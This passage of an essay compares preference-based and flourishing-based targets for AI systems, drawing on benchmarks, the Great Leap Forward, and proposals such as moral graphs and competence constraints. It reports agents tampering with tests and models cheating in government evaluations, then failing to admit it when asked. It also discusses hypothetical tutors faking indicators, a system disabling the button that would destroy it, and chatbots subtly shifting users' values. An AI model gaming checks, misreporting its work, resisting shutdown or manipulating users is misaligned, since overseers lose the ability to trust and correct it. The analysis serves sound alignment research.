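These rates aren't evidence for either family of targets, since an agent that tampers with a coding test might also tamper with a literacy test. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on the same tasks suggests that how developers train a model can greatly affect the damage it does, whatever its target.

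Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is a poor check. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, cheating rates ranged from 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

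### Scoring a good life

People who want AI to serve flourishing now have measures of it, but these measures have weaknesses. The Flourishing AI Benchmark (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) asks models 1,229 questions about seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. Other language models judge many of the answers. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100, and none did acceptably well in every area.

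The benchmark combines the areas with a geometric mean, so one very low score pulls the overall score down more than it would in an ordinary average. If a model scored 90 in six areas and 10 in the last, an ordinary average would give it 79, but a geometric mean gives it 66. This doesn't help if the designers forgot an area, and some people will think that faith shouldn't be on the list. The larger gap is that the benchmark scores what a model writes, so a model could score well for its advice about friendship and still take up the evenings its users used to spend with friends.

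The Global Flourishing Study instead uses people's own ratings of their happiness, health, sense of meaning, character, relationships and financial security, mostly on scales from 0 to 10. Researchers are following more than 200,000 adults in 22 countries over several years. In the first results, from 2025, Indonesia came out near the top and Japan at the bottom, so the measure is at least not just a proxy for national wealth.

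But the ratings may also reflect how readily people in each country choose high numbers. And because people rate themselves, the study may miss hardship that they don't report. Sen found this problem in Bengal, where malnourished widows hardly ever complained of ill health. A flourishing target that relied on such ratings would share a weakness that its supporters usually attribute to preference targets. Medical examinations and blood tests avoid this problem, but they can't measure meaning or friendship. The study also records how people are doing, not what they are free to do. It doesn't include children, so it offers little help to the designers of a school tutor.

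### The harvest on paper

China's Great Leap Forward is probably the worst case of a state pursuing a collective target using false measurements. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government set out to industrialise and collectivise the country rapidly to create a communist society with plenty for everyone. Its working targets were tonnes of steel and grain. Officials sent peasants to make steel in backyard furnaces while crops rotted in the fields. The government had disastrously given steel too much weight relative to food. Local officials also competed to report enormous harvests, and some had peasants transplant rice from several fields into one to impress visitors. The state based its share on the reported harvests, so many villages had too little left to eat. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, but many historians put them at around 30 million.

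Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no democratic country with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. He reasoned that newspapers report hunger that officials hide from their own government, and that voters and critics give the government a motive to act. China's leaders had neither a free press nor this pressure during the Great Leap Forward. Sen wrote that they believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it.

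Sen's rule may have exceptions, and critics point to Malawi, a young democracy that had a famine in 2002. Still, the mechanism is convincing, and it doesn't depend on whether the government aims at flourishing or at preferences. China's leaders wanted people to eat, but the officials who wrote the indicators also depended on them for their careers, and nobody could safely contradict the officials. An AI planning system that graded its own results would have the first fault, and a government that banned criticism of the system would add the second.

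The comparison with India also shows a limit of free speech. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that because India's death rate in ordinary years was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused. Indian newspapers reported sudden hunger well but seldom covered chronic undernourishment.

### Do complaints correct the target?

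The main argument that preference targets are safer is that when the system misjudges what someone wants, she complains and the developer adjusts it.

Sometimes this works, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. But the person has to notice the harm and connect it to the system, and the complaint has to reach someone with a reason to act. The pupils in the Turkish trial who copied answers didn't notice that they were learning less. Twitter's users could tell a researcher that they disliked the political posts, but the ranking learned mainly from what they did. A bystander may have no feedback button.

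A system can also reduce complaints without reducing harm. Suppose 1,000 pupils are falling behind, 30% of them notice, and a fifth of those who notice complain. The school receives 60 complaints. If the tutor praises everyone so warmly that only 3% notice, the school receives 6. A developer who counts complaints will think the tutor has improved, and training on those counts would reward the praise.

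An exam set by someone else would show that these pupils were behind, even if none of them complained. This is an advantage of a flourishing target, but it disappears if the tutor's developer writes the exam or another copy of the same model marks it, because the tutor and the examiner may then share the same blind spots.

A system that aims at flourishing can also take complaints. A school board with a standard for good education can hold open meetings, while a company that targets preferences can train a model on ratings once and never ask again. So the argument supports keeping channels for complaint open, but gives little support to using preferences as the target.

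### Are needs steadier than wants?

Those who favour flourishing can argue that their target is more stable, because wants change with mood, fashion and advertising, while everyone always needs food, safety and company. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the Global Flourishing Study for patterns that recur across countries, such as the importance of social connection and childhood experiences. But they also cite it for trade-offs that depend on the setting, so it supports only part of the argument.

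Our knowledge of a need may change even when the need does not. In the 1890s many prisoners in the Dutch East Indies ate plenty of polished white rice and developed beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. Milling had removed a vitamin that nobody yet knew about. Every prisoner had always needed it, but no official had listed it as a need.

Steadiness also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose a million pupils have tutors that follow their individual wishes, and each tutor independently has a 5% chance of teaching its pupil badly. About 50,000 pupils will be taught badly, and their classmates' better results will help to reveal the problem. If all the tutors instead follow one list of needs, with a 5% chance that the list is badly wrong, the expected number is the same, but if the list is wrong, every pupil is taught badly and there are no better-taught classmates to compare them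 with.

Errors in real preference-based systems are often less independent than this, because one company may train one reward model for everybody. A flattering chatbot is then wrong for millions of people at once. For well-understood needs, such as children learning to read, the chance of a bad list is also far below 5%. The argument from steadiness therefore works well for a short list of basic needs and gets weaker as the list grows.

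### Is it safest to keep options open?

A system that preserves people's options doesn't have to know what they want or what is good for them. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggested that such an objective might be safer than one that maximises utility directly. In Yang and colleagues' grid experiments, an assistant that maximised its user's freedom disempowered a bystander in fewer layouts than one that tried to infer the user's goal.

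But Heitzig and Potham's system makes other assumptions. It relies on its world model, its model of human behaviour and its set of possible goals, and any of these can be wrong. Suppose parents can appeal against a school placement online, but only in the majority language. If the world model omits the language barrier, the system will count the appeal as an option for every family and have no reason to restore it for those who can't use it. The objective can also leave something out. Unless being free of pain is among the goals, a system could leave a woman in constant pain and measure no loss, as long as she could still do everything else.

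Correcting this target also poses an unusual problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that people can fix a wrong objective only if the machine doesn't hinder them. Heitzig and Potham's system would usually leave its pause button alone but disable the button that destroys it. And if language models write the system's world model, as Djaffal and colleagues tested, an AI decides which options are counted.

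Preserving options is sensible when we know little about a choice, especially an irreversible one. It isn't the safest target overall, because its assumptions are harder for an ordinary person to check than a bad rating or a missing item on a list.

Preference targets probably do less damage than flourishing targets when people can feel the harm and go elsewhere, as with a bad film recommendation. Flourishing targets probably do less damage when the harm is slow or hidden, as with lost learning or vitamin deficiency, provided that someone independent measures it. Neither does well when the system's operator controls both the complaints and the indicators.

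### Floors, limits and doubt

The people who choose a target can also protect against mistakes in it by setting a floor, a minimum that the system may not trade away. If the tutor may not reduce the pupil's 2 units of language, it stops at 5, 5 and 2, which is worth 5.89 instead of 4.90. The constraints in *Position* are floors of this kind.

Floors help even when the measure is bad. Suppose the tutor can fake the language indicator with a quarter of the resources that real improvement takes. It would use half a unit to fake a score of 2, then divide the remaining 11.5 units between the other goods. The pupil ends up at 4.80, which is below where she started. But this is much better than the 2.83 she gets when the tutor maximises the fake indicator, because a tutor that has faked enough to meet the floor has no reason to fake more. A floor doesn't protect a good that nobody thought of, though.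 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that keeps everything outside its objective unchanged, which would solve this, but they accept that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of things.

Limits on optimisation don't require a complete list. One such limit is the soft maximisation that Heitzig and Potham use. Suppose a tutor can pick any of 100 honest lessons that score 1, or a trick that fools the test and scores 2. A full maximiser always picks the trick. With the soft rule described earlier, the tutor picks it 2% of the time when β is 1, but 91% when β is 10. Even at 2%, a tutor that gives 1,000 lessons a day would use the trick about 20 times a day, so soft maximisation isn't enough if a single use does serious harm.

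Limiting how fast the machine changes the world can also reduce the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a case where people can replace the machine's objective at regular intervals. If the machine may destroy one good for a negligible gain in another, people can guarantee no better outcome than switching it off at once. But if it wastes nothing and changes the world only a little between reviews, they can ensure that each step helps by listing the goods that matter most at that moment. For the pupil at 4, 3 and 2, another unit of language would help more than another unit of anything else, so language should go on the list first, though it may be the hardest of the three to measure in practice.

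Combining frequent reviews with a freeze on everything outside the tutor's objective works better still. If the tutor may adjust only quick help and language in the first period, it reaches 4.5, 3 and 4.5, worth 5.97. If it then adjusts only quick help and marks, it reaches 3.75, 3.75 and 4.5, worth 5.99. The pupil gets almost the full 6.00, though the tutor never has more than two goods in its objective. This works only if the reviewers know what the pupil lacks, and they won't if the tutor writes their reports.

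A system that is uncertain about its target gives some probability to several accounts of what matters. Suppose the tutor thinks there is a 50% chance that language matters as much as the other two goods and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. It will give the pupil about 5.3 of each of the other goods and 1.3 of language. If language does matter, she ends up at 5.77. Had the tutor put the chance at 10%, it would have given her almost no language and she would have ended up at 5.13, slightly worse off than when she started. Uncertainty also gives the tutor a reason to ask, as in Russell's assistance games, but only about possibilities it already takes seriously. If it gives no probability to language mattering, somebody else has to raise the possibility, perhaps a grandmother who can no longer understand what the children are saying.

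## Can one target combine preferences and flourishing?

The grandmother's warning helps only if she can change what the tutor aims at. Three recent proposals would give people like her a say by fixing part of the target and letting people choose the rest. They fix different parts, so they differ on what should happen when someone's choice conflicts with the fixed part.

### Choosing your own flourishing

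Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, call their proposal positive alignment. It requires an AI system to be safe and cooperative, with basic values that at least leave room for liberty and different ways of life. It leaves everything else about the good life for users and communities to choose.

In practice, a developer would train an adaptable base model and other organisations would build on it. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. An online community might elect a council to decide how strict its AI agents should be. Members of a professional body might write shared values for a model, and those who disagreed could leave with a copy of the rules and change it. Independent auditors would check whether a model follows the values advertised with its package. Laukkonen and colleagues want many groups to decide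 what is good for people because they think this knowledge is scattered and local, and that any central definition therefore ends in paternalism or authoritarianism.

Some of the parts exist. Laukkonen and colleagues describe Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system that connects a general model to small models that each represent a community, so developers can add a community without retraining the general model. Another system, CoPE, applies a written content policy, so a community can change its rules by rewriting the policy. But they acknowledge that few of the institutions have been tried at scale, and they want long-term studies of whether people gain skills or become dependent.

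Safety limits override unsafe choices. A harder case is a sect that wants a tutor to hide every other way of life from its children. The fixed commitment to pluralism seems to rule this out, and Laukkonen and colleagues accept that designers can't stay neutral when values are fundamentally opposed. They suggest arbitration for disputes between communities but don't say how an arbitrator should decide. They also leave open when a system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of her long-term good.

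The obvious objection is that a person who picks her own flourishing goals is just getting what she prefers. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that consented guidance neither imposes goals nor grants every wish. Suppose a woman learning Portuguese tells her assistant not to speak English to her on weekdays, and it declines when she asks for English on Tuesday. It has served her considered preference over her momentary one, but the goal has authority only because she chose it. The objection is therefore largely right for a single adult, though that isn't much of a problem for her, since she agreed to the arrangement. The homeschooling package, by contrast, satisfies the parent's preference but applies a standard of flourishing that her child did not choose.

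### A grammar for values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, using what it calls thick models of value. Suppose a user of a social network wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. An AI system can serve the company perfectly and still fail the user, because the recommendation system records her engagement and not whether she found the connection she wanted.

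They think the two usual ways of representing values are too thin. A preference ranking mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and leaves out people's reasons. Plain text, such as a company's written principles, is too open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't specify whether a model should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas.

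A thick model limits what can count as a value without listing the correct ones, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of limit, which designers can combine:

- **Form.** A value must be part of living well, and not just a means to something else. "Acquiring wealth" fails this test.
- **Practice.** A norm must have a real social basis, such as a community that accepts it.
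- **Function.** A value should hold up from many people's points of view, or a norm should help people with different interests live together.
- **Improvement.** A new value must correct an omission in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values comes first. Respect for the listener, for example, might settle when to be blunt and when to be tactful.

So the designers decide what form a value must take, and the people whose values the system collects supply the content. If someone offers a slogan, the system looks for a value behind it and records that instead. This can filter out too much. A father may want good exam marks for his daughter because they are her way out of poverty. The marks are only a means, but a tutor that ignored them would serve her badly.

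Few researchers work this way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found that 79% of the alignment papers it reviewed neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and only about 3% used thick descriptions. Edelman and colleagues call their approach mostly theoretical.

### Fifteen minutes with an interviewer

The part with the most evidence is a method for collecting values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried it on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and told GPT-4 what the chatbot should take into account in its reply.

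When someone answered with a rule or slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the rule protected, or asked about a time the person had lived by it. It then wrote a values card, a short list of what that person pays attention to when making such a choice. One card was about helping the girl find people with more life experience. Almost everyone (97%) ended up with a card, and the median session took 15 minutes.

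GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the situation it applied to. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants thought it was fair, even if their own value didn't win.

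### The tutor's moral graph

Suppose the school board uses this method to set the tutor's target. It begins with a situation in which a pupil types "do question 4" before trying the question.

A father tells the interviewer that the tutor should just give the answer. Asked about his daughter, he remembers her crying over fractions at ten at night, and watching for signs that she had stopped taking anything in. His card is called "Knowing when to stop". A teacher begins by saying "no answers, ever", and her card, "Her own first step", is about spotting what a pupil could do alone. A nurse who is retraining failed mathematics at school. Her card, "A way back in", is about finding the last thing a pupil understood and a question the pupil can solve from there.

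For a pupil who hasn't tried yet, most participants agree that moving from the father's card to the teacher's is a gain in wisdom, and so is moving from the teacher's to the nurse's. The teacher's and the nurse's cards each have one arrow pointing to them, so counting arrows gives a tie. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a card that itself has support. With the usual settings, the nurse's card scores 47%, the teacher's 34% and the father's 18%. Similarly, in the trial, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion ranked at the top under PageRank but not under a plain count of votes.

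Participants might well rank the father's card first for an exhausted pupil late at night. The graph can hold both rankings because each arrow applies to a specific situation.

The company then trains the tutor by having a person or an AI model score its draft replies against the winning card. On Monday afternoon, the tutor asks the pupil what she last understood and offers an easier question. At ten at night, it shows her the solution and suggests she stop. A mother who dislikes either reply can look up the card behind it and how people voted. Klingefjord and colleagues propose this training step but leave it to future work. In a sample conversation, they instead prompted GPT-4 to follow the cards.

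The problem of language comes up again in group work. One family's card is about everyone at the table being able to follow, and another's about a pupil using her grandmother's words at school. The method is to look for a difference between the situations where each value applies, or for a third value that balances the two, such as taking turns to explain. If neither can be found, the graph gives no recommendation and the model uses its own discretion. That happened about 4% of the time in the trial, but these are the disputes that parents will care about most. The school board should settle them itself and publish its reasons.

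Finally, the board has to pay the company. Edelman and colleagues propose intermediaries that bargain for large groups of users and pay AI companies by how much those users benefit, judged by the users' own values. The school system could do this for its million pupils by paying for problems they can later solve alone rather than for minutes spent with the tutor. It shouldn't pay for test scores alone, which Edelman and colleagues use as their example of a measure that pushes aside a wider, unstated goal, such as producing creative citizens. They haven't tested this kind of contract either.

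### Whose values did the interview find?

In the trial, GPT-4 interviewed the participants, wrote their cards and then wrote stories designed to make a change of values look like growth. The participants' agreement may partly reflect how well GPT-4 writes. Klingefjord and colleagues call this kind of model bias an obvious drawback.

A later experiment makes the worry more concrete. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Even so, people who had chatted prioritized personal interests over social ones more than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's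 scale. The gap had almost vanished by the next task. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their priorities moved.

That last result weakens the evidence from satisfied participants, since people may approve of an interview without noticing that it influenced them. But the experiment didn't test values cards, and a school could reduce a temporary effect by asking people to confirm their cards a week later.

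Klingefjord and colleagues reply that their cards are harder to distort than opinions because they come from choices people have made. People who began with slogans were as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. Edelman and colleagues add that preferences are no easier to collect, because there are endless pairs of options to ask about and a researcher needs some theory of value to pick the questions. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ratings are neutral, but it doesn't show that a given card is accurate. Edelman and colleagues say their open problems include telling real moral help from subtle manipulation.

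### Competence within limits

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan fix how the system must behave and leave most of the good life open. Its objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, judged by results instead of her approval. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how it may do so. (The *Position* abstract for the ICML conference lists all four together as a floor.)

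The user's goal determines which results count. A course could increase a pupil's earnings, her independence or her sense of citizenship. Where people disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between goals as a legitimate trade-off. This does not settle who would choose the goal for a million pupils.

Kazeev and Phan sort human differences into three tiers. The system adapts freely to surface matters such as language, formality and date formats, though not to imperial units. On real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, it presents the range of reasonable views or fits its advice to the user's culture. It does not accommodate values that break a constraint, however many people hold them. In one survey they cite, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan don't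 want an assistant to help a graduate get a government job through a relative, as one trained on local preferences might.

When a request conflicts with a constraint, the constraint takes priority, and if no acceptable answer exists, the system refuses. The constraints can also conflict with each other, for example when a law requires an AI system to mislead. If the law only requires leaving something out, as with Europe's "right to be forgotten", the developer should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission. If a law requires false statements and doesn't permit silence, Kazeev and Phan say developers must obey or leave the market. So a government can ultimately override the constraints.

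Critics may say that the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each item is judged against something outside anyone's preferences: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

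This works well for accuracy, since a vaccine works or fails in the same way everywhere, but less well for lawfulness. A government could ban the smaller language from schools, enforce the ban evenly on everyone, and pass the test of predictable rules. The floor may also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They say it keeps an AI system from endorsing caste segregation, including in marriage. But a matchmaking assistant could help a family find a bride of their own caste while being accurate, honest, lawful and very competent. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain, and those limits would have to prevent this. The limits would probably rest on something like Nussbaum's equal dignity, which has no external benchmark.

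Kazeev and Phan haven't built a system on this plan. They point out that companies already train models to be accurate and honest even when raters would reward something else, which suggests that parts of the plan are feasible.

### Shares for rival theories

A developer who doesn't know whether preferences or flourishing is the right standard could give each some influence. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a moral theory a credence, and *Accounting for Context* (2026) is about how to shape credences for value alignment. The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the developer's credence in that theory and add the results.

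Suppose the developer has 60% credence in a theory based on the pupil's wishes and 40% in one based on her development. The first scores a finished answer at 10 and a hint at 0, and the second does the reverse. The answer then has the higher expected score, 6 to 4. But the two theories have no common unit, so the second could just as well score the hint at 20, which would put the hint ahead, 8 to 6. Comparing Ana's utility with Ben's raises the same problem for people that this raises for theories. The tutor that was unsure whether language mattered could avoid the problem only because both of its accounts measured welfare on the same scale.

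One solution is to give every theory the same number of points to spread across several decisions. With 10 points each, the result might be:

| Decision | Wishes (60%) | Development (40%) | Weighted points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the topic of the exercises? | 8 for the pupil | 2 for the tutor | 4.8 against 0.8 | The pupil picks |
| Answer or hint? | 2 for the answer | 8 for the hint | 1.2 against 3.2 | The tutor gives a hint |

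The theory with less credence still determines the answer to the question that receives most of its points. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested a related idea, an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. In 2021 the AI researchers Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested voting between theories on agents in simple simulated trolley problems, where saving several people means harming one, a setting very different from tutoring.

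Giving every theory equal points isn't neutral, because a theory on which homework hardly matters gets as many points as one on which a child's future depends on it. But without a limit on points, extreme theories dominate. At 1% credence, a theory that puts a million points on one option contributes 10,000, far more than the others combined. A theory that forbids lying absolutely in effect puts infinite weight on avoiding every lie, so any credence above zero would be enough for it to determine the result. A developer who wants honesty to be absolute would do better to make it a constraint, as Kazeev and Phan do, and divide influence only over the remaining options.
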